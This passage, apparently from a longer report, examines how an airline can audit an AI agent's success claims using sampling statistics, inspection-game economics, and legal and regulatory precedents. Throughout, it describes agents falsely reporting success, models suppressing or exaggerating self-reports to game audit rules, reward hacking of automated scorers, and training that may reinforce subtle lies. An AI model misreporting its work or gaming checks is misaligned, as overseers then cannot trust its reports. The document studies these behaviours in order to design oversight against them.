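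The airline can use the same method to test whether fewer than 2.5 percent of its claims are false. If it expects a rate of about 1 percent, it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.975 for each true claim and by 0.01/0.025 for each false one. With no false claims, the score reaches 20 after 197 audits, compared with 119 in the fixed test. Each false claim adds about 60 audits. In return, the airline can look at the score after every audit and continue for as long as it likes without exceeding the 5 percent risk. If the true rate is 1 percent, it will need about 500 audits on average.

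The paper ballots are an independent record, like the airline's payments database. The rule of counting every ballot when the evidence is weak is also worth copying, because an inconclusive audit then never counts as a pass.

The comparison with elections has limits. An election is over once officials confirm the winner, but the agent makes new claims every day, and passing one batch doesn't certify the next. A few miscounted ballots also do no harm unless they change the winner, while every false refund claim affects a customer, even in a batch that passes.

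### When failures come in groups

A thousand runs of one model on one template, such as the same refund request with different names and amounts, are not independent observations, because an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. If all thousand are clean, the 3/*n* rule gives a claim error rate of at most 0.3 percent. That limit may hold for requests that follow the template, but the runs provide little evidence about requests that involve a different type of fare or trigger an unfamiliar error message.

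Suppose the airline picks 20 templates at random and audits 20 runs of each. The agent makes a false claim in every run of two templates and in none of the others. That is 40 false claims in 400 audits, or 10 percent. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is too small because the airline has in effect observed two bad templates out of 20. That result is consistent with anything from about 1 to 32 percent of templates being bad.

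Usually the runs of a template agree only partly. If the airline audits *m* runs of each template and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, then

effective number of audits = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 400 audits spread over 20 templates are worth about 60 independent ones. If the airline audits two runs from each of 200 templates instead, the same 400 audits are worth about 308.

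Grouped failures matter less if the airline only wants to know what happened last month. If it draws 400 claims at random from last month's 10,000, the usual margin of error holds however the failures cluster, because the outcomes have already happened and chance affects only which claims it draws. Mozer distinguishes this from estimating the underlying process's error rate, which the airline needs to decide whether to accept next month's claims. If one outage of the payment system caused 500 false claims last month, a random sample would correctly estimate the rate at about 5 percent. But next month might have no outages or three, and auditing more of last month's claims won't help the airline predict how many.

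Staff should record the template, date and model version of every audited claim so that they can see whether false claims cluster. If they find a cluster and search the unaudited claims for the same cause, they should correct any false claims they find but leave them out of the estimated error rate, because the search was not random.

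## Audit rates that make false claims unattractive

Random audits show an airline how many of its agent's claims are false. The prospect of an audit can also lead people and firms to make fewer false claims, if audits are frequent enough and getting caught is worse for them than being honest.

### When a false claim stops paying

Let *g* be what a claimant gains from a false claim that nobody catches, and *F* what it loses when an audit catches one, both compared with admitting failure. With an audit rate *a* and a detection probability *d*, the chance of getting caught is *ad*, so a false claim yields on average

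(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adF*

This is negative, and the false claim does not pay, when

*ad* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

If *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, false claims become unattractive once the audit rate passes 20 percent, provided that every audit of a false claim catches it. If audits catch only 65 percent of the false claims they check, the rate has to pass 0.20/0.65, or about 31 percent. If they catch less than 20 percent, even auditing every claim is not enough.

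The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to taxpayers deciding how much income to report. For a taxpayer, *g* is the evaded tax and *F* is the fine on top of it. If the fine equals the evaded tax, evasion is no longer profitable at a detection rate of 50 percent. At Denmark's ordinary audit rate of about 4 percent, the fine would have to be 24 times the evaded tax to deter evasion.

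Danes are much more honest than this suggests, mainly because employers and banks also report their income. Another possible reason, according to Kleven and colleagues, is that the risk of detection grows with the amount hidden. If so, hiding a little more makes it likelier that everything already hidden will be found, so a low audit rate and a modest fine can still limit evasion.

Regulators often audit far less than they would need to in order to deter false claims. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) gives the example of Ontario's environment ministry, which could inspect about 5,000 of its 125,000 facilities a year, or 4 percent. Suppose that honestly reporting its pollution would cost a firm $10,000 in lost business, and that the penalty for hiding it is $100,000. Hiding it costs only $4,000 on average, so the firm hides it.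 The ministry would need more than 12,500 inspections a year to make hiding pollution cost more than reporting it.

### Announcing an audit rate and being bound by it

The deterrence condition assumes a fixed audit rate. Suppose the airline audits 21 percent of claims and its agent stops making false ones. Each further $5 audit finds nothing, so a manager who decides case by case whether an audit is worthwhile will stop auditing, and the agent will again benefit from making false claims. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*.

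Agarwal and colleagues analyse their solver and auditor as players in such a game. With the agent as the solver and the airline as the auditor, the analysis has two steps:

1. A false claim is worth 1 to the agent, and an audit that catches it costs the agent 5 (the 1 it had gained and a further 4). At an audit rate *a*, the false claim yields 1 − 5*a* on average, which is zero at 20 percent.
2. An audit costs the airline $5, and catching a false claim saves it $200. If a share *x* of claims is false, an audit yields $200*x* − $5 on average, which is zero at 2.5 percent.

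If fewer than 2.5 percent of claims were false, the airline would stop auditing and false claims would increase. If more were false, it would audit everything and the false claims would disappear. The only equilibrium is an audit rate of 20 percent with 2.5 percent of claims false.

If the agent's penalty for getting caught rises from 5 to 10, the audit rate falls by half, to 10 percent. The airline's costs and savings have not changed, so 2.5 percent of claims are still false. Cheaper audits do reduce the share of false claims, to 0.025 percent if each audit is a 5-cent database lookup. The share rises when audits also impose costs on honest claimants. If an audit costs $5 and each audit of a true claim also delays a customer, at a cost of $20, the share is (5 + 20)/(200 + 20), or about 11 percent.

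The basic acceptance rule has the same 2.5 percent threshold, because an airline that reapplies that rule to every claim behaves just like this auditor. An agent that responded to audits would make as many false claims as the rule allows.

The evidence on this paradox is mixed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes Pradiptyo's version of the game, rebuilt with mostly British evidence, in which harsher punishment again made enforcement less likely. But in the laboratory tax games that Kleven and colleagues review, mostly played by students, higher penalties consistently made people more honest, although the effect was small at realistic penalty levels. The inspection game predicts a weaker response than this. However, the experimenters set the audit probability, so no inspector could relax when penalties rose, and the results apply more to fixed audit rates.

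Penalties can also matter if the players learn by imitation instead of calculating. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually pushed everyone to one extreme, and high penalties made it more likely that crime died out. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked, while intermediate ones worked worst. An airline with one agent and a few auditors is not much like either population, but could easily go through the same cycles if managers cut audits after every clean month.

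A binding commitment removes the paradox. If the airline commits to an audit rate just above 20 percent and cannot lower it, a rational agent's rate of false claims falls from 2.5 percent to zero, with about the same amount of auditing. Higher penalties also become useful again, because doubling the agent's loss lets the airline halve the audit rate without weakening deterrence. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that when an overseer commits to an audit policy, higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help.

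An airline could announce an audit rate of 20 percent and quietly check only 5 percent. To bind itself to the announced rate, it could have software draw the sample and require someone outside the refunds department to approve any reduction.

The airline also needs enough staff to keep its promise. Suppose its AI checker flags 120 of each day's 1,000 claims, including 80 percent of the false ones, but staff can review only 60. If they pick those 60 at random, they catch 40 percent of the false claims. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce this kind of congestion instead of deterrence. It argues that when human reviewers are scarce, the checker's false alarms matter as much as its ability to detect violations.

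### How the choice of audits changes reports

The airline's choice of which claims to audit can matter as much as how many it audits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using reports about reasoning instead of task success. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced its answer. In a hiring question, the factors might include the candidates' identity, qualifications and punctuality. To check a rating, a verifier changes that factor several times and counts how often the answer changes. Each test requires another query, so the verifier can check only some of the ratings.

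A verifier that concentrates its checks on the factors the model rates as most important penalises honesty. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. Three tests can never give exactly one half, so even the honest rating has an average squared error of 0.083, which lowers the model's score. A factor rated zero isn't checked, so that rating doesn't lower the score. If the verifier instead chooses factors regardless of their ratings, a factor rated zero is as likely to be checked as any other, and the rating's average squared error is 0.33.

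The most precise results come from a synthetic agent, a program that calculates the highest-scoring report. When a factor's chance of being checked was proportional to its rating, the program rated 36.9 percent of factors at zero instead of at their true influence. When the audits did not depend on the report, all its ratings were truthful. When the verifier reserved 10 percent of the audit budget for such audits and allocated the rest by rating, about 98 percent of the ratings were truthful. When the program received a bonus for each checked factor it had reported, it exaggerated, rating factors with no influence at about 0.39.

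Actual language models followed these incentives less reliably. Zhang and colleagues had five Qwen and DeepSeek models choose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose suppression under proportional auditing and the truth under report-independent auditing, but this shows little more than an ability to pick the largest number from a list. They adapted much less when the prompt described only the audit policy. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional auditing did lead to more suppression, most clearly in the two strongest models, though Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

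The airline would create a similar incentive if it audited only the claims that its agent hedged, because the agent could avoid audits by sounding certain. Some random audits would expose confident claims to checks too, but 10 percent of the audit budget might be far too little. If the airline has 1,000 claims and 100 audits, 10 of them random, a confident false claim has about a 1 percent chance of being audited. With *g* = 1, the agent would gain on average from making that claim unless *F* were at least 99. A small share of random audits was enough for the synthetic agent because it gained only fewer checks by misreporting, but an agent that falsely reports a refund may gain the whole reward for completing the task.

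An airline might also skip audits of tasks that the agent admits it failed. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, point out that if polluting firms can escape audits by admitting a violation, a firm with a large violation can admit to a small one. Similarly, an agent that left 40 files unread could admit to missing only one.

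Das and colleagues analyse how to divide audits among claims of different value, such as applications for benefits. The overseer sets an audit rate for each kind of claim, and audits always expose false claims. In one of their examples, a modest claim pays 1, a larger claim pays 2, and getting caught falsely making the larger claim costs 4. At an audit rate of *a*, someone entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4*a* from lying, which is more than the honest claim pays if the rate is below 25 percent. Below that rate, audits recover some penalties but deter nobody. As the rate passes 25 percent, the overseer's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. An airline that relies on deterrence but is unsure of *g* and *F* should therefore audit well above the calculated rate.

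They also compare fixed audit rates with adaptive ones, which the overseer sets after seeing the overall pattern of claims. They prove that adaptive rates offer no advantage if no single claimant can noticeably affect that pattern and penalties rise at most in proportion to the value of the claim. The proof does not cover policies that respond to the results of earlier audits, so it gives no reason to avoid auditing more after a bad month or a model update.

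Audit policies that depend on past results may deter more false claims with the same budget. Oestreich reviews models in which a regulator moves firms it catches into a group with tougher enforcement. Those firms have an extra reason to comply, because compliance gets them out of the group. In theory, this can persuade firms to comply even if they would ignore purely random audits. An AI agent has this extra incentive only if future audits affect its behaviour. Even if they don't, the policy still directs checks to the task types where false claims have been common.

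### How taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit

Kleven and colleagues' Danish experiment also tested whether people change their reports when they expect an audit. In 2008, the tax agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees about a month before the filing deadline. The agency told some recipients that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of their group. Other employees received no letter. All of the employees had recently received their pre-filled tax returns, so the researchers could see who then changed the figures.

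Without a letter, 13.4 percent of employees changed their total net income. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely because more people revised their income upwards. Threatening a guaranteed audit had about twice the effect of threatening a 50 percent chance of one. The effect was small partly because employees have little income that only they report. Even a guaranteed audit may not find such income, so the letters raised the probability of detection by less than the probability of an audit.

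Actual audits also affected later reports. People the agency audited in 2007 increased their reported net income by 2,554 kroner more the following year than people it had not audited. That was 45 percent of the average amount the audits had uncovered. The letters had less effect on people with a recent audit, probably because they already expected close scrutiny.

Audit threats do not always work as intended. Kleven and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment with about 1,700 taxpayers in Minnesota, in which the people with the highest incomes reported less income after receiving a threat, although this could have been due to chance.

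The gradual response in Denmark is compatible with the sharp threshold in the deterrence condition, because taxpayers differ in what they could gain and in how likely they think they are to get caught. A higher audit rate therefore deters only some of them. Copies of one AI model may all have the same threshold, if they have one at all, so they could all switch between false and honest claims at the same audit rate.

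### Whether an AI agent responds

An agent caught making a false claim usually starts its next task with the same weights and no memory of the audit, whereas a taxpayer can remember an audit or read a warning letter. The airline's audit rate can affect the agent only through its training, its instructions or the people who build and deploy it.

Training can make a model respond to audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with an automated scorer whose weaknesses the model could learn to exploit. In some runs, they randomly replaced a share of the scores with those of better scorers, and fined responses that the original scorer had greatly overrated. They held the product of the audit rate and the fine constant, so Becker's reasoning predicts equal deterrence whatever the audit rate.

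| Audit rate | Fine | How often AI judges preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training, where a rare, large penalty lets a few responses dominate an update. Auditing 5 percent of responses without any penalty gave 68.0 percent, so the penalties seem to matter as well as the better scores. The experiment measured the quality of answers from a model with under two billion parameters, so the effect on success claims by large agents could differ. Still, a developer training an agent to report honestly has reason to prefer many small penalties to a few large ones.

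They also tried auditing only responses on which two scorers disagreed by more than a set limit. Slightly more responses than expected then fell just below that limit, an excess of 3.7 percent compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, but it may be an early sign of the bunching seen among taxpayers and factory auditors.

A model trained this way has adapted to the developer's audits, not the airline's. Unless someone gives it the airline's audit rate, it can't tell whether the airline checks 5 percent of refunds or 50 percent. The airline's findings can change the model's behavior only if the developer receives them and uses them in later training.

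Telling the agent about audits takes little effort, but the effect is hard to predict. In peralice's experiment, a line describing the task as a benchmark greatly reduced shortcuts by Claude Fable 5.2 and barely affected Fable 5.1. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found similar variation when three models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Vetoing high prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under every form of oversight. A veto is a more direct intervention than the prospect of an audit, so a warning might work even less reliably.

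Overseers could also hide which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines in theory how this uncertainty could lead a misaligned agent either to reveal itself or to behave as its overseer wants. This works only if the agent cannot tell tests from real work and its choices depend on the consequences of each.

The airline can find out whether its own agent responds to audit warnings by running a version of the Danish letter experiment. It could randomly add one of three lines to each refund task: that staff will check 5 percent of reports against the payments database, that they will check 50 percent, or that the report should be accurate. The airline should audit at the rates it announces, but it can look up every refund in the database to measure the outcome. If both audit warnings work no better than the request for accuracy, the agent is probably responding to the reminder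 and not to the risk of getting caught. The airline would need about 370 failed tasks in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the false-success rate from 45 to 35 percent.

If the stated audit rate doesn't change the agent's behavior, the airline should audit as much as it needs to catch errors and measure how often they occur, not to deter the agent. The deterrence condition may still apply to the agent's vendor. Suppose the vendor earns $1 for every reported success, but must return that dollar and pay another $4 whenever an audit finds the report false. If audits detect every false report they examine, false reports lose the vendor money on average once the airline audits more than 20 percent of them. Unlike the agent, the vendor can respond by retraining the model or adding its own checks.

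## Penalties for false reports and leniency for admitted failure

Suppose the airline charges its vendor $5 for every failed refund, whether the agent admitted the failure or reported a success. The vendor gains nothing by making its agent honest, and it gives up the chance that a false report goes undetected. To encourage honesty, the airline has to charge more for a false report than for an admitted failure. US law has treated government contractors this way since the Civil War.

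### How the False Claims Act punishes the report

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government or causes someone else to submit one. It also covers false statements that could influence whether the government pays. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor can be liable even if it avoided finding out that its claim was false. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud.

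A contractor that admits missing a requirement may lose the work or have to fix the problem, but it has not deceived the government into paying. MORSECORP, which had reported an inflated cybersecurity score, paid $4.6 million to settle. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the score until three months after the government subpoenaed it. A whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf received $851,000 of the settlement, or about 18 percent.

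Whistleblowers typically receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and they start most of the cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,297 new whistleblower suits that year, compared with 401 investigations that the government opened itself. The number of suits and the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments were both records. However, the total includes money the government may never receive, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen that is on appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

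The whistleblower provisions are also being challenged in court. In September, a federal appeals court threw out a ruling against them but sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026).

Audits can also start a case. LOGZONE had given itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 before government assessors scored it at −170, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no insider was involved. The company settled without a finding of liability. An AI agent has no colleagues to inform on it, so an airline that uses one has to rely more on audits like this and on complaints from customers whose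 refunds never arrive.

### Why a named person signs

Many self-certification schemes require a named official to sign. Under CMMC, for example, a senior official at each contractor must affirm that the company complies. The signature makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew of a problem, and it gives the official a reason to ask questions before the report goes out.

There is little good evidence that signing makes people more honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more truthful when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, and some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020, the same researchers and two others ran six more experiments with nearly 5,800 people and found no effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated data in its largest experiment. These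 studies were about where people sign, so they provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. US chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, but that rule came with many other reforms, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

A signature probably matters mostly because the signer can face consequences if the statement is false. An agent can't face comparable consequences, and Greenblatt's agents sometimes output their certification sentence when it was false. The airline should instead have an employee sign a statement that the employee can vouch for. A manager who signs off 1,000 refunds a day without looking at them can't vouch for them, but could honestly sign a statement that staff drew 300 random claims last month, checked them against the payments database and found four false.

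### Charging less for an admission

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that leniency for those who confess need not weaken deterrence. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random. Anyone who confesses pays a fixed charge and avoids examination. If that charge equals the expected penalty for staying silent, or is slightly lower, violators confess. They expect to pay about as much as before, so the act is no more attractive.

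The airline could write this into its vendor's contract. Suppose that, as before, the vendor earns $1 for each reported success and pays a total of $5 if an audit shows the report was false. The airline audits 25 percent of reports, always accurately. Staying silent about a false report costs the vendor an average of 0.25 × $5, or $1.25. If the airline also charges $1.25 for each false report the vendor withdraws voluntarily, the vendor loses 25 cents on average per false report, whether or not it confesses.

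Suppose the vendor sends 10,000 reports a month, finds that 400 are false, and withdraws them. The airline then audits a quarter of 9,600 reports instead of a quarter of 10,000, which saves 100 audits, or $500.

This saving is the main benefit in Kaplow and Shavell's model, but the airline gains far more from learning about the failures. Its audits would have caught only 100 of the 400 false reports. If each of the other 300 would have cost the airline $200, and the vendor withdraws them in time, the airline avoids $60,000 in losses. Kaplow and Shavell mention this kind of benefit only in a footnote, with the example of a toxic spill that is easier to clean up when the company reports it early.

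The charge for confessing a false report can be too high or too low. At $5, the vendor would do better to stay silent and hope to avoid detection. At $1, it would only return its fee, so it could report every task as a success and correct the record later at no cost. The right charge also depends on how accurate the audits are. If they catch only 80 percent of the false reports they examine, the expected penalty for silence falls to $1, and the charge for confessing has to fall too. If the airline stops auditing, the vendor can stay silent at no cost, and no discount will get it to confess.

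Kaplow and Shavell also guard against people admitting a small violation to hide a large one. When they extend their model to acts of differing severity, the authority most often examines people who admit nothing, less often examines those who admit a minor violation, and never examines those who admit the worst one.

Real discounts for confessing are often too small. Under the False Claims Act, a company can pay double damages instead of triple if it discloses everything within 30 days of learning about a violation, cooperates fully and acts before it knows of any investigation. Before legal fees and other penalties, a company that caused a $1 million loss would pay $2 million if it confessed and $3 million if it got caught. The company would expect to save money by confessing only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above two-thirds. Kaplow and Shavell made the same complaint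 about law enforcement generally. The Justice Department also gives credit for disclosure when it negotiates settlements, so the discount may be larger in practice.

In their model, violators know what they have done. But an agent that has unknowingly misread the payments database cannot report the error, and its vendor will find it only by checking. Leniency therefore has to make it worthwhile for vendors to look for errors as well as to admit them.

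### What companies confessed to the EPA

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has offered leniency to companies that disclose their own violations. The agency's fines include one part that recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules and a "gravity" part that punishes the violation. The agency waives the whole gravity part if the company finds the violation through systematic self-auditing, discloses it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. It waives 75 percent of the gravity part if the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. Under the 2000 version of the policy, companies had 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 to correct it.

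By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations, and the agency called this a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) used cases from 1994 to 1999 to compare about 3,400 disclosed violations with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those the agency found. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's ordinary administrative cases.

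The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. In 511 of the violations, it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries that contained sulphuric acid.

The structure of the discount may explain much of this. A company that confesses still pays the part of the fine that recovers its savings. If the gravity part is a share *x* of the fine and the chance of detection is *p*, confessing is cheaper when

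*x* > 1 − *p*

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the agency waived $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the fine. Confessing was worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of getting caught was more than about 2 percent. A factory that had put off buying expensive pollution controls would have saved much more. If those savings made up half of its fine, it would gain from confessing only if its chance of getting caught exceeded 50 percent.

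Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation against the alternatives. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. A company that confesses to illegal emissions may invite private lawsuits, and some companies may have reported small violations to distract from large ones. The policy also excluded violations that had caused serious harm, so its design produced some of the skew.

Regulators could still use minor confessions to identify companies that monitor themselves well. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 plants that had disclosed violations with similar plants that had not. After disclosing, the plants had 20 percent fewer accidental toxic releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year against an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17 percent.

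Releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent at plants with clean recent records, but Toffel and Short found no clear change in either at plants with recent violations. The abstract of the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports the improvement without mentioning this difference.

Disclosure wasn't random, so the plants that came forward may have been about to improve anyway. The plants also reported their own releases, and those that disclosed had fewer inspections that might have caught an omission. Still, the two papers are compatible, because a confession from a company with a clean record can be a good sign even if the violation is trivial.

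An overseer should expect an agent's admissions to cluster in the same way, where the agent loses least by making them. Suppose random audits find 50 minor failures and 50 serious ones, and the agent had admitted 45 of the minor ones and 10 of the serious ones. It admitted 55 percent of its failures overall, which looks fairly honest, but only 20 percent of the serious ones. The airline should therefore calculate the admission rate separately for each level of severity.

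### Who pays when the agent's report is false

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare. Penalties for an AI agent's false reports therefore have to be applied during its training or imposed on a company.

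| Penalty | Whom it moves | How quickly | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | The model, if its developer has the audit results | At the next model update | The model learns to hide failures, or to report too many |
| Less autonomy | The developer, which loses business | At once for the airline, slowly for the developer | Staff stop recording false reports so that they can keep the agent |
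| Withheld payment | The vendor | At the next invoice | The vendor steers its agent away from hard tasks |
| Legal liability | The developer or the deploying firm | Often after years | Companies avoid looking for problems, or say less |

The training signal is the only one of these that changes the model directly, and its effect depends on what the grader can detect. Suppose a false report gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and a penalty of 4 if the grader catches it. The grader catches half of the crude false reports, such as a claim to have run tests that don't exist, but only a tenth of the subtle ones. The average reward is −1.5 for a crude false report and 0.5 for a subtle one. Training would remove the crude ones and reinforce the subtle ones, and the developer, seeing fewer detected lies, might conclude that the model had become honest. Increasing the penalty from 4 to 10 would make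 the average reward for subtle reports negative too.

But large penalties can produce too many reports of failure. If an agent earns 1 point for a true claim of success, loses *F* points for a false one and gets nothing for "not sure", it should claim success only when its chance of being right exceeds *F*/(1 + *F*). For an airline that pays $5 for a check and loses $30 on a false claim, the right cutoff is 83 percent, which requires a penalty of 5. A penalty of 50 raises the cutoff to 98 percent. An agent that was 95 percent sure would then send its work to staff, and the airline would spend $100 on 20 checks for each $30 loss it prevented. If a false claim cost the airline $200, the right cutoff would be 97.5 percent, and nearly all of the extra checks would be worthwhile.

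Taking work away from the agent is the fastest way to limit the damage, because the airline doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but it teaches the agent nothing. The airline should base the decision on false reports found in random audits, not on how many failures the agent admits. If the agent loses autonomy for admitting failures, the vendor has a commercial reason to supply a model that admits fewer of them.

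Withholding payment gives the vendor a reason to retrain its model or check the work before reporting. The airline can strengthen this incentive by paying a little for an honest report of failure. In the contract described earlier, paying 20 cents for such a report lowers the audit rate needed to deter false reports from 20 to 16 percent, because the vendor then gains less by lying. A payment that is too large would encourage the agent to give up on any refund that costs more than a few cents of computing to process.

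Legal liability can take years to have an effect. MORSECORP settled about four years after it submitted its false score, and LOGZONE settled after nearly five. A developer could replace its model many times in that time, so liability is better suited to changing how companies supervise their agents. A contractor that let an agent fill in its cybersecurity score and submitted the result without reading it could face the argument that it acted in reckless disregard of the truth.

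Placing liability on the deploying firm encourages audits, since that firm holds the records and decides whether to look at them, while placing it on the developer encourages a fix that reaches every customer. However, either company might respond by checking less for false reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that when a firm finds its own violation, it produces documents a court can demand and informs employees who might talk. A log of an agent's false reports would carry the same risk. The two propose reducing a fine to the extent that the firm's own auditing helped the regulator detect the violation, even if the firm never came forward. The firm then has no reason to avoid an audit out of fear of what it might reveal.

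### False statements by AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

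The law is milder than the False Claims Act. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that a safety claim is false therefore has less reason to come forward than an employee of a defence contractor, who might receive a share of the settlement.

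Penalties for false statements can also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies are safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The law's disclosure requirements partly prevent this, because a large developer can't stay silent about the matters its framework has to cover, but it can still say less in interviews and blog posts.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has little bearing on ordinary success claims. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Even serious incidents can fall outside the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. New York and Illinois have since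 enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Claims about how well an AI product works fall under consumer-protection law instead. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when independent tests had found 53 percent accuracy on general text. The commission's final order that August barred the company from claiming such accuracy without reliable evidence. The commission doesn't have to prove that a company knew its advertising was false, which makes these cases easier to bring than those under the False Claims Act. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the immediate penalty for exaggerating may be small.

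An airline can protect itself better by writing the vendor's advertised figure into the contract, along with the number of random audits that will test it.

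## Writing and running the deployment rule

Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 booking requests a month, such as moving a family to a new flight after a cancellation. The booking database records every change, but a staff member has to read the customer's request to tell whether the agent made the right change. Each check costs $4. The agent succeeds on 90 percent of requests and reports 40 percent of its failures as successes. The airline therefore receives 9,400 success claims a month, of which 400 are false, a claim error rate of about 4.3 percent.

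At that rate, a $4 check pays for itself if a false claim would cost the airline more than about $94 ($4 divided by the error rate).

| Loss from a false claim | Claims a month | Expected loss per unchecked claim | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, such as a missing meal request | 8,000 | $1.28 | Accept, subject to a random sample |
| $500, such as a flight on the wrong day | 1,200 | $21.28 | Check every claim |
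| Irreversible, such as giving up a seat on a full flight | 200 | Varies | Check before the action takes effect |

If the agent wrongly gives up a seat on a full flight, another passenger may take it within minutes. A later check would find the mistake but not prevent the loss. The software should therefore hold such an action until a staff member has checked it against the customer's request.

The airline also audits a random 5 percent of all claims, including those that staff have already checked. That makes 470 audits a month, in which it expects to find about 20 false claims, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points on the rate of false claims. Within that margin, the break-even loss ranges from $66 to $165, so sampling error would not change how the airline treats the $30 and $500 claims, but it could change how it treats a claim with $100 at stake.

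If every category has the same error rate and staff catch every false claim they check, the airline spends about $7,500 a month on checks and loses about $9,700 to false claims that it accepts. The total of $17,200 is less than half the $37,600 it would cost to check everything. If the airline checked nothing, it would lose about $35,700, plus whatever the irreversible mistakes cost.

### The rule as a policy

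The airline's policy could read as follows:

1. Claim. For each item in the customer's request, the agent reports "done", "not done" or "not checked". If it leaves an item out, the airline treats the item as "not checked". A report is a success claim only if every item is "done".
2. Record. An hour after the agent finishes, the airline's software saves a copy of the request and the booking record. The agent cannot edit the copies.
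3. Category. The software assigns each request to a loss category, using a list that the finance department maintains.
4. Checks. Staff accept claims in the $30 category, check every claim in the $500 category, and approve irreversible actions in advance.
5. Checker. The people who check do not work for the booking team. They see the request and the record but not the agent's explanation, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
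6. Sample. Each Monday, the software randomly draws 5 percent of the previous week's success claims and 5 percent of its admitted failures, for staff to audit.
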